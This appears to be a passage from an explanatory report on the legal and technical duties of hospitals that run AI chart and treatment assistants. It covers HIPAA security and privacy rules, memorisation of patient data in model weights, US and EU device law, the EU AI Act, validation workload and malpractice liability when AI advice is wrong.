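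| Risk analysis | Hospital and vendor each do one | Both do one, and the hospital's covers the remote connection | Hospital does it alone |
| Access control | Hospital controls its users; vendor controls its staff | Hospital controls its users and the support accounts | Hospital controls all accounts |
| Audit logs | Each logs its own systems | Hospital also logs support sessions | Hospital logs everything |
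| Integrity | Both protect the PHI they hold | Both, including during repairs | Hospital protects records, index and outputs |
| Contingency plan | Hospital plans for outages; vendor plans for its own systems | Hospital restores the system, perhaps with the vendor's help | Hospital restores the system alone |
| Breach notification | Vendor tells the hospital, which notifies patients and authorities | Same, if the breach is on the vendor's side | Hospital must detect the breach and notify |
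| Required documents, kept for six years | Each keeps its own | Each keeps its own | Hospital keeps them all |

A hospital can lawfully use a cloud model if the vendor signs a business associate contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sign these contracts for certain business products but not for their free consumer chatbots, according to Medcurity's *Can You Put PHI Into an LLM?*. The contract limits what the vendor may do with PHI and requires it to protect the information and report breaches. A hospital should also check whether the vendor keeps prompts or uses them for training. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) points out that a clinician can leave the protected service without noticing, by opening the same chatbot on a personal phone.

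### Why local does not mean compliant

Keeping PHI in the building is not enough to comply with HIPAA, though vendors sometimes advertise local models as compliant for that reason. An employee can still look up a neighbour's records on a local server, and a criminal can still encrypt the server and demand a ransom.

The hospital has to begin with a risk analysis. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.308 Administrative safeguards* (2021) requires "an accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to the PHI it holds. For a language model, this means finding every place where the software keeps a copy of that information. The prompt may remain in a chat history or error file. A search index may contain passages from every chart, and the overnight backup may copy all of it. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations* quotes a provision that also requires the hospital to re-evaluate its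 security after relevant operational changes, and adding a model with access to the record system is such a change.

Access control applies to software as well as people. Many assistants connect to the record system through one account that can open any chart. If the assistant doesn't apply the user's own access limits, a receptionist could ask about a colleague's HIV test and get an answer that the record system would have blocked. The assistant should retrieve only what the user is allowed to see. The audit log also has to identify the user, because investigators can't trace snooping from entries that name only the assistant.

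To protect integrity, the hospital has to prevent improper changes to the charts, the search index and the stored outputs. It should also check that downloaded model files match the developer's published copies, since an altered file could change the model's answers without changing any record.

According to Interhack, the rule also requires plans for backing up data, recovering from a disaster and operating in an emergency. A hospital with one server and no spare graphics processor may lose its assistant for days. The outage matters little if staff can search charts by hand, but the emergency plan has to describe how they will do it.

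Breach duties apply even when no outsider has attacked the system. Holland & Hart explains that an impermissible disclosure counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the disclosure compromised the information. The hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. It must also notify HHS within 60 days if the breach affects 500 or more people, and alert the media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state. The notification duty covers only "unsecured" information, so it doesn't apply if a thief takes a server whose disks are encrypted to HHS's standard but doesn't get the key.

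Under section 164.316, the hospital must keep its security policies, and written records of the actions and assessments the rule requires, for six years from the date each document was created or was last in effect, whichever is later. This covers the risk analysis for the assistant, for example, but not every prompt. State law and the hospital's own schedule usually determine how long to keep medical records.

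A small clinic might be safer running the model in the cloud. A large cloud provider can monitor its systems all night, while a clinic with one part-time technician may take weeks to install a security update. Running the model locally gives the hospital more control, but this improves security only if someone has the time and skill to use it.

### How an outside company gets back in

A local installation can acquire a business associate without anyone deciding to appoint one. The usual routes are ordinary maintenance.

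- **Remote support.** A technician who shares a doctor's screen to fix a fault may see a patient's chart. If the vendor needs such access, the hospital must have a contract first. It can avoid this by reproducing the fault with an invented patient. HHS also lets a hospital treat a vendor's employee who works mainly on its premises as part of its own workforce, which brings her under its training and discipline.
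- **Telemetry.** Much software automatically sends its maker usage counts and error reports. A count of questions per day contains no PHI, but an error report may include the question that caused the crash.
- **Off-site backup.** HHS guidance from 2016 says a cloud provider that stores electronic PHI for a covered entity is a business associate, as Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016) reports. That is true even if the provider holds only encrypted data and doesn't have the key, according to Bricker Graydon's *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services*.
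- **Outside tools.** Some assistants search the web, or pass difficult questions to a larger cloud model when the local one is busy. The search terms can carry a patient's details with them.

HHS has enforced the contract requirement for storage. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* describes a settlement with an organisation that had stored the PHI of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a contract.

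A hospital can test a vendor's claim that no data leaves the building. Its network staff can block all outgoing traffic from the server, run the assistant for a day and see what the server tried to send. They should repeat the test after every update, because a new version may turn telemetry back on.

### The proposed Security Rule

The current Security Rule classes encryption as "addressable" rather than strictly mandatory. A hospital must encrypt data if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise it must document why encryption isn't, and use an equivalent measure if that is reasonable. A hospital would struggle to justify leaving a server full of patient charts unencrypted.

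HHS proposed a stricter rule in January 2025. It would remove most of this flexibility and require encryption and multi-factor login, with limited exceptions. Hospitals would also have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how PHI moves through it. CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026) says the proposal would explicitly cover AI systems that handle patient data.

None of these proposed changes is in force. In July 2026, HHS moved its projected date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). It also reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that the dates are estimates and that the existing rule applies in the meantime. The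 proposal would give organisations about eight months after publication to comply, so even on HHS's timetable the new duties would not begin until early 2028.

The proposed rule's wording may also change. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association objects that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. A hospital buying a server now can still prepare cheaply by encrypting its disks and listing the assistant's data flows, which a sound risk analysis under the current rule would include anyway.

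### May the model read the whole chart?

The Privacy Rule generally requires an organisation to use or disclose only the minimum PHI necessary for the purpose. An assistant that searches ten years of notes to answer one question seems to use far more than that.

Published advice conflicts on whether HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard applies to AI prompts. Medcurity, which sells compliance services, says it applies to them as it does to any other disclosure. Holland & Hart says the standard doesn't apply to disclosures for treatment. The exemption in section 164.502(b) is worded more narrowly. It covers disclosures *to a health care provider* for treatment, and a provider's requests for PHI for treatment. A hospital that runs a model on its own records is using PHI internally, which the exemption doesn't mention. A cloud AI vendor usually isn't a health care provider, so the exemption doesn't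 clearly cover sending it a chart either.

The minimum-necessary standard rarely prevents a treating doctor from using a chart assistant. HHS guidance allows a hospital's policies to give doctors and nurses access to the entire record where their work requires it, as long as the policies say so and justify it. Nobody has to review each use. The same justification can extend to a model searching on a doctor's behalf, since the doctor can't know in advance which note contains the answer. Restricting the model's input too much could also hurt patients. For example, withholding scanned letters from the assistant to meet the standard would make the lumbar puncture error more likely.

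The standard is more restrictive for billing, quality reports and other administrative work. A letter to an insurer about one operation probably doesn't need a patient's psychiatric history. The hospital can run all these tasks on one model and set a different limit for each on what the software retrieves.

### Prompts, outputs and the patient's right to see them

A prompt or an answer is PHI if it contains health information about an identifiable patient. Removing the patient's name may not be enough, because "the 74-year-old in bed 12 who needs a lumbar puncture" identifies one person to anyone who knows the ward.

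Patients have a right to copies of PHI in their *designated record set*. Under eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions*, that set includes a provider's medical and billing records and any other group of records "used, in whole or in part" to make decisions about individuals. It therefore almost certainly includes an AI-written summary that a doctor saves in the chart. Holland & Hart considers that drafts typically fall outside the set if nobody saves them or relies on them clinically.

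The separate log of accepted and rejected suggestions is harder to classify. HHS guidance excludes quality-improvement records that nobody uses to make decisions about individuals, and a log that only quality staff can open seems to fit that exclusion. But the log also contains answers that doctors relied on, and the patient could argue that each was part of a record used to decide her care, even if the hospital now keeps it for another purpose. Her argument is stronger if clinicians can open the log and consult old answers, because the definition covers the whole group of records, and HHS says it doesn't matter whether anyone used them to make decisions about the patient who is asking.

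A cautious hospital would record in the patient's chart any output that influenced care, and decide in advance how to answer a request for the rest of the log. The patient may also ask the hospital to correct an AI summary in the designated record set. The hospital can refuse if the summary is accurate and complete, but someone has to compare it with the original notes to find out.

According to GAO, a rule that takes effect on 19 January 2027 will give hospitals 15 calendar days instead of 30 to answer access requests, with one possible extension of 30 days. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that they must comply by mid-July 2027, 180 days after the effective date. The rule also defines an electronic health record to include records that clinicians and staff consult. That could strengthen a patient's claim to stored AI answers, although it isn't yet clear how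 HHS will apply the definition to them.

### Fine-tuning: care operations or research?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's own discharge summaries, which changes the model's weights. If an open-weight model is only used to answer questions about charts, its weights don't change and retain nothing from the charts, though the surrounding software may store chart data.

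A hospital may use PHI without the patient's permission for its own "health care operations". These include quality improvement, provided that the primary purpose isn't to produce generalisable knowledge. The regulation defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". To use PHI for research, a hospital generally needs each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. It has other options if it removes some or all identifiers from the data.

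A hospital that trains a model on 20,000 of its own discharge summaries so that drafts follow the house format is probably conducting health care operations, since it wants better summaries for its own patients. If it trains the model in five ways to find out which works best for hospitals in general, and plans to publish the answer, it is probably doing research. A plan to publish doesn't by itself make the work research, because a hospital can also publish what it learned from an improvement project. The team should write down its main purpose before training begins and reconsider the classification if that purpose changes. Without that record, a later decision to publish will look like the original plan.

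HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard applies to model training as a health care operation. Training a model to arrange a summary probably doesn't require patients' addresses.

A vendor can't justify using PHI to develop its own products by calling that work part of the hospital's operations. Holland & Hart notes that a business associate may use PHI only as its contract allows, and generally not in ways the Privacy Rule would forbid the hospital. If a contract clause allows the vendor to "improve our services," it's worth asking whether that includes training a model for other customers.

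### Removing identities before training

Information that a hospital has properly de-identified is no longer PHI, and creating it counts as a health care operation. HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification. Under *safe harbor*, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and all dates directly related to a patient except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under *expert determination*, a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents why.

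Structured data are fairly easy to de-identify because details such as birth dates sit in labelled fields. Doctors' notes are harder because they can also mention a patient's employer, a daughter's wedding or a public office such as mayor. If 100,000 notes contain five identifiers each, software that finds 99% of them misses 5,000. Removing dates also removes information that a model may need, such as whether a fever began before or after surgery. An expert might approve shifting all of one patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves their order and the intervals between them.

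De-identification suits fine-tuning better than everyday chart search, where the hospital has to know whose chart it is searching.

### Whether the weights can leak patient data

A model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models continued the passages word for word. They estimated that GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Memorisation increased with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage appeared in the data. The effect of repetition is a concern for hospitals that train models on their own notes, because clinicians routinely copy yesterday's note into today's.

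Early medical evidence was more reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model that fills in missing words, on hospital notes with invented names inserted. They then tried to recover which patient had which condition, but simple methods could not do so to any meaningful extent. This result may not apply to current chart assistants, which use far larger models that write whole passages.

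*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li et al., 2025) examined models trained further on medical text, including more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. It found memorisation in every setting tested, at higher rates than earlier studies had reported for general text. Some of what the models repeated was useful or harmless, such as guidelines and standard disclaimers, but some was sensitive clinical content.

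The danger to a patient from a model memorizing her records depends on what an attacker must already know. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., 2025) tested a model trained on structured health records and found that it leaked more when the attacker started with more information about the patient. An attacker who needs a dozen of her laboratory results to extract a thirteenth gains little, but if a name and birth date are enough to reveal an HIV diagnosis, the model is unsafe to share.

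HIPAA's text doesn't mention model weights, so it doesn't settle when they count as PHI. In its January 2025 proposal, HHS took the view that PHI in training data and prediction models is protected. It is prudent to treat weights trained on identifiable notes as PHI, with the same encryption and access limits as the notes. Before publishing the weights or sending them to a vendor for repair, the hospital should determine whether HIPAA permits the disclosure.

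Even if the weights stay on the hospital's computers, a fine-tuned model can repeat what it memorised from a patient's chart to a nurse whom the record system would stop from opening that chart. The hospital can't simply delete one patient's data from the weights, and retraining without it may be expensive. It can reduce the risk by de-identifying the text and removing duplicates before training. To test for leaks, it can also plant records of invented patients in the training data and later try to extract them. Recovering one would prove that the model leaks, but failing to recover any would show only that those attempts didn't work.

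For many purposes, a hospital can avoid the risk by leaving the model's weights unchanged and having the software retrieve passages from the chart for each question. The record system's permissions can then still apply, and new answers reflect corrections to the chart once the index updates.

### Records with stricter rules

The Privacy Rule generally treats all PHI alike, except psychotherapy notes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). These are a mental health professional's notes on the content of counselling sessions, kept separate from the main record. The hospital needs the patient's specific authorisation to use or disclose them, with limited exceptions such as the professional's own use for treatment. Running the model locally does not remove this requirement, so the hospital should keep these notes out of the assistant's index.

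Records from substance-use treatment programmes fall under a separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, which is generally stricter than HIPAA. Disclosure usually requires the patient's written consent. But a programme can send records to an AI vendor without consent if the contract includes the terms Part 2 requires, as Holland & Hart explains. HHS has accepted complaints about Part 2 violations since 16 February 2026, according to HIPAA Guide's *The Deadline for Updating Notices of Privacy Practices Has Passed*.

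Running the model locally avoids that disclosure, but Part 2 can also restrict the sharing of records within a hospital. If an addiction clinic and an orthopaedic ward use the same assistant, its output could reveal a patient's treatment for opioid dependence to a surgeon when the clinic had no right to share it. The hospital needs to mark Part 2 records before building the index and set up the assistant to enforce any limits on consent. State laws may add restrictions on HIV, mental health or reproductive records.

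The European Union's GDPR divides responsibility similarly. The hospital is normally the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, and a cloud vendor acting on its instructions is a *processor*, which needs a contract. Running the model locally with no outside access removes the need for a processor and avoids transferring data outside the EU. The hospital still needs a legal basis for using health data, appropriate security and usually a formal assessment of the risks to patients. It must report most breaches to the data protection authority within 72 hours, where possible, compared with HIPAA's outer limit of 60 days. Europe's data protection authorities have been clearer than HHS about model weights. In a December 2024 opinion, they said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that its developer has to show that the likelihood of extracting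 anyone's data from it is insignificant.

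## When the hospital takes on the developer's duties

A hospital downloads an open-weight language model, writes its own instructions for it, connects it to a library of treatment guidelines, and offers it to its doctors and nurses as an assistant. When a clinician describes a patient, the assistant suggests treatments and links to the guidelines it used.

The model's output is equally advisory whether the hospital runs it locally or buys it as part of a vendor's product. The doctor sees the same kind of suggestion, has the same few minutes to check it, and can miss an error just as easily. But running the model locally can change who has to prove that the assistant is safe. With a purchased product, the vendor has decided what it is for, tested it and written the warnings. The company that released the open-weight model has never seen this hospital's instructions or guideline library, so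 it can't have tested the assistant that clinicians use.

### US device law and software made in-house

The FDA's four criteria apply to software no matter who wrote it. If the assistant lists options for non-urgent conditions and shows the guidelines behind them, it may meet all four, in which case the hospital has no duties under device law. If the hospital adds a sepsis prompt, that function is a device, and the hospital must work out whether it counts as the device's manufacturer.

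The main text is FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), which the agency's 2026 decision support guidance lists as still in effect. The policy doesn't count licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they make or alter medical software solely for their own practice. They don't have to register with the FDA, list the product or apply for clearance. The FDA gives the example of a doctor who builds a phone-based heart recorder for his patients. He can let other physicians in his group practice use it, even if the group is a telehealth network. He becomes a manufacturer if he distributes it and labels or promotes it for general use by other physicians.

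A hospital is not a licensed practitioner in this sense, and engineers probably built most of its assistant. In *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, Thompson and Snyder (2023) argue that a doctor who writes an algorithm for her own practice should be safe from FDA regulation, but a hospital that hires engineers may not be. They reason that the FDA leaves practitioners alone because state medical boards supervise them, but that these boards aren't equipped to review software. Some states also forbid corporations to practise medicine.

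Thompson and Snyder also cite a 2011 FDA rule on software that stores and transfers data from medical devices. In that rule, the agency stated that a hospital is a manufacturer if it develops such software and uses it clinically. This is good evidence of how the FDA has thought about hospitals, but Congress removed most software of that kind from device law in 2016. Thompson and Snyder also point to the FDA's plan to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use. That precedent has weakened since they wrote, because a federal court in Texas struck down the resulting rule in March 2025.

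The hospital can reasonably reply that its medical staff resembles a large group practice, since the FDA's own example extends a "practice" well beyond one doctor. Neither the statute, the FDA's policy, nor enforcement has settled the matter. *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes health systems that know some of their software falls within FDA oversight but carry on as before because the rules are ambiguous and enforcement is light. A cautious hospital can keep every function within the four criteria, or ask the FDA before adding one that falls outside them.

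Giving the assistant to another hospital weakens the claim to the exemption. A separately owned hospital is hard to describe as part of the same practice, and publishing the assistant online with a description of its medical use would look like offering it to physicians generally. Sharing it with one neighbouring hospital without promoting it is a less clear case, because the FDA's wording depends on general availability. Functions that meet all four criteria avoid this problem, because device law doesn't cover them even when hospitals share them.

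The company that released the model is probably not the manufacturer in these cases, provided it doesn't market the model for medical use. The FDA excludes suppliers of general-purpose tools and platforms on similar grounds. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the agency suggests evaluating the final product as configured, "not the foundation model standing alone", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

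US health-record certification doesn't fill the gap, because its model-card rules don't cover tools that a hospital builds itself (HIT Consultant, 2025). A hospital that had certified its own record system might count as a developer under those rules, but they end on 28 December 2026.

### The European exemption for in-house devices

In the EU, the assistant is almost certainly a medical device because it provides information for treatment decisions. It would normally need a CE mark, which shows that the maker has completed the required assessment, and a notified body would have to take part in that assessment. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation exempts devices that a health institution both makes and uses.

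MDCG, a group representing the member states, gives software that a hospital develops for its own staff as an example of a device made in-house in its non-binding *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023). MDCG also counts combining existing products into a new device as making one, and the hospital has done this. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* describes three AI systems that a German hospital developed in-house.

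The exemption removes the notified body but leaves much of the other work. The hospital must:

- meet the relevant safety and performance requirements for commercial devices, including continuous risk management that covers users' mistakes
- make and use the device under an appropriate quality management system
- document its design, manufacture, performance and purpose in enough detail for the authorities to check
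- justify in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance
- publish a declaration that identifies the device and explains any requirement it doesn't fully meet
- give the authorities information about the device on request
- review experience from clinical use and correct faults
- keep the device within its own legal entity and below "industrial scale", which the regulation doesn't define.

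Member states can also restrict particular types of in-house device.

The written justification may be the hardest condition for this hospital to meet. MDCG's examples of specific needs are clinical, such as a device for children when the commercial ones are only for adults, and MDCG rules out devices that a hospital makes purely to save money. Keeping patient data in the building is a sensible reason to run a model locally, but it is doubtful whether that counts as a need of a particular patient group. The hospital must also keep watching the market, and should start moving to an equivalent commercial product if one meets its patients' needs.

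Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, consider this condition easy for software to meet, because adding or changing a feature makes it different from anything on sale. Even if that formally meets the condition, an authority could still ask whether the extra feature serves a clinical need.

The hospital can share the assistant with a second hospital only if both belong to the same legal entity. Several hospitals under one organisation can be a single legal entity, and one hospital building can contain more than one. The hospital can't transfer the assistant to a separate entity, but it can share a written procedure for making it, because MDCG doesn't treat a protocol as a device. The second hospital would then make its own version and documentation. It is less clear whether the instructions written for the model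 count as a protocol or as part of the software. The exemption also doesn't cover an app that patients use at home.

The proposed revision of EU device law would loosen these limits. A hospital could transfer an in-house device to another health institution if public health, patient safety or patient health justified it. It could also keep using the device for ten years after an equivalent product reached the market.

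Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, expect this to help hospitals that build tools. They point out, however, that every medical device is meant to serve patient health, so requiring that purpose for a transfer excludes very little. They also warn that a software company could supply its product through a hospital's quality system and reach patients without undergoing its own assessment. A draft report in the European Parliament would also drop the public declaration, making such arrangements harder to notice.

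### When the hospital becomes a provider under the AI Act

Article 25 of the AI Act sets out when an organisation that changes an AI system takes over the provider's duties. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these circumstances:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
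- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a treatment adviser could fall under the last of these. A hospital that starts with only a downloaded model may be a provider even without Article 25, because the Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to providers that put systems into service as well as those that sell them.

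Being a provider brings heavy duties only if the system is high-risk. An in-house device doesn't need the third-party assessment that would make it high-risk, so MDCG (2025), guidance issued jointly with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, lists in-house devices as not meeting the Act's high-risk conditions for regulated products. The hospital would therefore also not have to assign competent people to oversee the assistant. This is odd, because it would have to do so for a similar assistant it had bought, even though an outside body would have assessed that one.

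The guidance isn't binding, and the hospital loses the exemption if it gives the assistant to a separate legal entity. The assistant would then need assessment by a notified body and would become high-risk, and from August 2028 the hospital would have the full duties of a provider.

A tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency is different, because Annex III of the Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk in their own right. Building the tool in-house wouldn't change that, as the Act is worded. Duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

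When Article 25 makes a hospital the provider, the original provider generally has to supply information and technical help, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital should check for such a statement before it builds anything.

### The work a vendor would have done

A vendor can give a hospital validation results for the product it sells, but a hospital that downloads a model gets at most the developer's results for the model alone. The hospital can run an open-weight model as often as it likes, but it can't tell from the weights what text the developer trained the model on.

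The FDA has suggested a partial remedy, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Model developers would file confidential information with the agency, and device makers could refer to it in their applications. That could help a hospital that applies for clearance, but not one whose assistant stays outside device law, because the information would go to the FDA rather than the hospital.

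The hospital therefore has to build its own test. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper lists ten areas that a maker might cover, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases the question. Nine apply to an assistant that only answers questions. If clinicians write 30 cases for each of the nine and run every case three times, they have 810 answers to grade, which takes 54 hours at four minutes per answer.

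A hospital that builds its own assistant hears about faults only from its own staff, whereas a vendor hears about them from all its customers. Suppose the assistant makes a particular dangerous mistake once in every 20,000 answers, and clinicians ask it 100 questions a day. The mistake will appear about once every 200 days, and someone still has to recognise it. A vendor with 100 customers of that size would have a chance to learn of it about every two days. The hospital can learn of more faults by exchanging reports with others that use the same model, but each hospital's assistant will have different instructions and guidelines, so a fault in one may not occur in another.

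A contract can require a vendor to fix faults and security holes within a set time. A hospital that runs its own system has to provide this support itself, and covering all 168 hours of the week takes a little over four full-time people, before holidays and sickness. Most hospitals won't staff an assistant that way. They can instead let any senior nurse switch it off at night, which is safe as long as staff can still find the guidelines without it.

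### A fixed model and one that changes overnight

A downloaded model stays the same until the hospital replaces it. Staff can confirm this with a checksum, a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does. Test results from March therefore still apply in October, and an investigator can rerun an old question on the same version.

HLTH (2026) reports that changes to an assistant's prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails can alter its performance, as changes to its model can. A hospital engineer who rewrites the prompts can do as much damage as a vendor who updates the model. The hospital should give each combination of model, prompts, guidelines and settings a version number, and rerun its tests before changing any of them.

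A fixed model also becomes outdated as the correct answers change. If guideline panels revise 5% of their recommendations each year, an invented but modest rate, almost 10% of the answers the model learned in training will be out of date after two years. The guideline library is meant to prevent this by letting the model base its answers on the current text. But when the search finds nothing or the guideline doesn't cover the patient, the model may still answer from its training, and the answer will probably sound just as confident. The FDA's discussion paper treats false confidence about outdated information as a safety failure. The hospital can test for it with questions whose correct answers changed after the model's training ended.

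The vendor of a hosted model may handle updates. A new version may cover newer drugs, but it may also behave differently on cases the old version handled well, and the hospital may not know about the change. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed set of test questions every night to detect unannounced changes. Some vendors let customers stay on one version for a time, but when the vendor withdraws that version, the hospital has to retest on the vendor's schedule.

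For a treatment adviser, a fixed model seems the better choice if somebody keeps the guideline library current. Staff can check for outdated answers, but a silent update can invalidate their test results. If nobody has time to maintain the library, the hospital would do better to buy a product from a vendor that maintains one.

### How well local models perform, and who can run them

Open-weight models can match hosted ones on written cases. In a 2025 comparison by Buckley and colleagues at Harvard, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B included the correct diagnosis in its list for 70% of 70 difficult published cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4, a difference of four cases that could easily be chance. Sandmann and colleagues, also in 2025, found that the open-weight DeepSeek models did as well as leading hosted models on 125 patient cases, and sometimes better. Developers have since replaced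 all of these models, so a hospital can't use these results to decide which model to choose today.

Both comparisons also used very large models. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A hospital would need 11 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to store the parameters. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces this to about 203 gigabytes and three processors, but that compression can change the model's answers, so the hospital has to test the compressed version. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on one processor, but a hospital can't assume that it scores as well as the larger model.

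Staff time may be a bigger obstacle than hardware. If each of the 270 test cases takes 20 minutes to write, the set takes 90 hours. Grading the first round adds 54 hours, and retesting after two changes in the first year adds another 108. The total of 252 hours is more than six weeks of one clinician's full-time work, not including maintenance of the guidelines and the server. A vendor's product would also need local tests, but the hospital could start from the vendor's results. A group of 20 hospitals can share this work, but a rural hospital with one part-time technician probably can't run such an assistant safely by itself.

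In its August letter to the FDA, the AHA (2026), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, asked the agency to address "infrastructure barriers" to measuring and evaluating AI. It also wants standards for checking AI devices after launch to apply to vendors and developers. Those standards could then apply to a hospital that builds its own device. According to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, some emerging US liability frameworks may also treat a health system that fine-tunes or heavily customises a tool as its developer.

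A small hospital could ask a larger partner to run the assistant for it, if the two can meet the rules on sharing. It could also limit the software to finding and displaying guideline passages, which leaves far less to test.

### Who holds each duty

| Duty | Vendor's product | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose, users and excluded patients | Vendor | Hospital |
| Settle its status under US device law | Vendor, which obtains any clearance | Hospital; unsettled whether it counts as a manufacturer |
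| Meet EU device law | Vendor, usually with a notified body | Hospital, under Article 5(5) if it qualifies |
| Test the finished product | Vendor, followed by the hospital's local test | Hospital |
| Keep medical content current | Vendor, if the contract requires it | Hospital |
| Control versions | Vendor issues them; hospital retests | Hospital |
| Collect and investigate errors | Both, with reports from other customers | Hospital, unless it shares reports with others |
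| Report serious harm from a device in the US | Both | Hospital, with a manufacturer's duties as well if it counts as one |
| Repair faults and security holes | Vendor, under the contract | Hospital |
| Protect patient data | Hospital, and the vendor if it handles PHI | Hospital |
| Look for discriminatory effects | Hospital, with information from the vendor | Hospital |
| Monitor performance and give clinicians time to review | Hospital | Hospital |
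| Judge the output for each patient | Clinician | Clinician |

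## Who answers when the advice is wrong

A doctor asks the hospital's AI assistant for a drug to prevent a man's migraines. The assistant suggests propranolol and adds that it found no contraindications. But the patient has asthma, which propranolol can make dangerously worse. His asthma is recorded only in a note from 2021, and the hospital has set the assistant to search only the last two years. Under the labelling, clinicians must verify every answer, but nothing on the screen shows how far back the search went. The doctor accepts the suggestion without asking the patient about asthma. A week later the patient has a severe asthma attack that leaves him with brain damage, and he sues for $1 million.

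The case is invented, but chatbots do make this kind of mistake. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the antiviral Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart drug. Taken together, the two drugs can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

The man can sue the doctor, the hospital, the developer or all three. To win a negligence claim in the US, he has to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury. He can't sue the assistant, because an AI system is not a legal person and so can't be a defendant or pay compensation (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026).

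### The doctor

Malpractice law compares the doctor with a reasonably careful physician in the same specialty and circumstances. That physician would ask about asthma before prescribing propranolol, so the doctor would probably lose the case, and following the assistant's advice would be a weak defence. A malpractice lawyer quoted by The Hospitalist warns about clinicians who accept such a suggestion without considering whether it suits the patient.

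If the assistant had warned about the asthma and the doctor had dismissed the warning as out of date, she could have lost that case too, and the hospital's log would show that the correct advice was on her screen. The two results are consistent in principle, because the legal test is whether her decision was reasonable, not whether she agreed with the software.

In practice, a jury judges the decision after learning whether the doctor or the tool was right. Suppose nine in ten of a tool's warnings are false. A doctor who reviews 100 warnings and dismisses 91 has made at least one mistake. The lawsuit will be about that mistake, and the jury won't see the 90 patients she spared an unnecessary change of treatment.

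Legal scholars disagree about whether doctors take a greater legal risk by following AI advice or by rejecting it. In 2019, Price, Gerke and Cohen suggested that malpractice law favours established practice, so doctors take a risk if they follow AI advice that departs from it. *Explainability matters* (2025) concludes that, from a purely legal perspective, following the AI's advice appears safer. Etkin and Joralemon add that as tools improve, failing to consult one could become malpractice. They advise clinicians to record their reasoning whether they accept or reject a suggestion.

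### The hospital

A US hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence at work. If the doctor is an employee, the man can claim her share of the damages from the hospital. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can protect the hospital, but courts in many states still hold it responsible if the patient reasonably believed the doctor was on its staff.

The hospital may also have been negligent in choosing, configuring or monitoring the assistant. The man's lawyer would likely challenge the assistant's two-year search limit, because a lifelong condition may appear only in older notes. The lawyer would want to know whether anyone tested the assistant with that limit, whether staff knew about it, and whether the hospital had received complaints. The Joint Commission's guidance on testing and monitoring is voluntary, but the lawyer could cite it as evidence of what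 a careful hospital does.

In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for more independent systems.

### The developer

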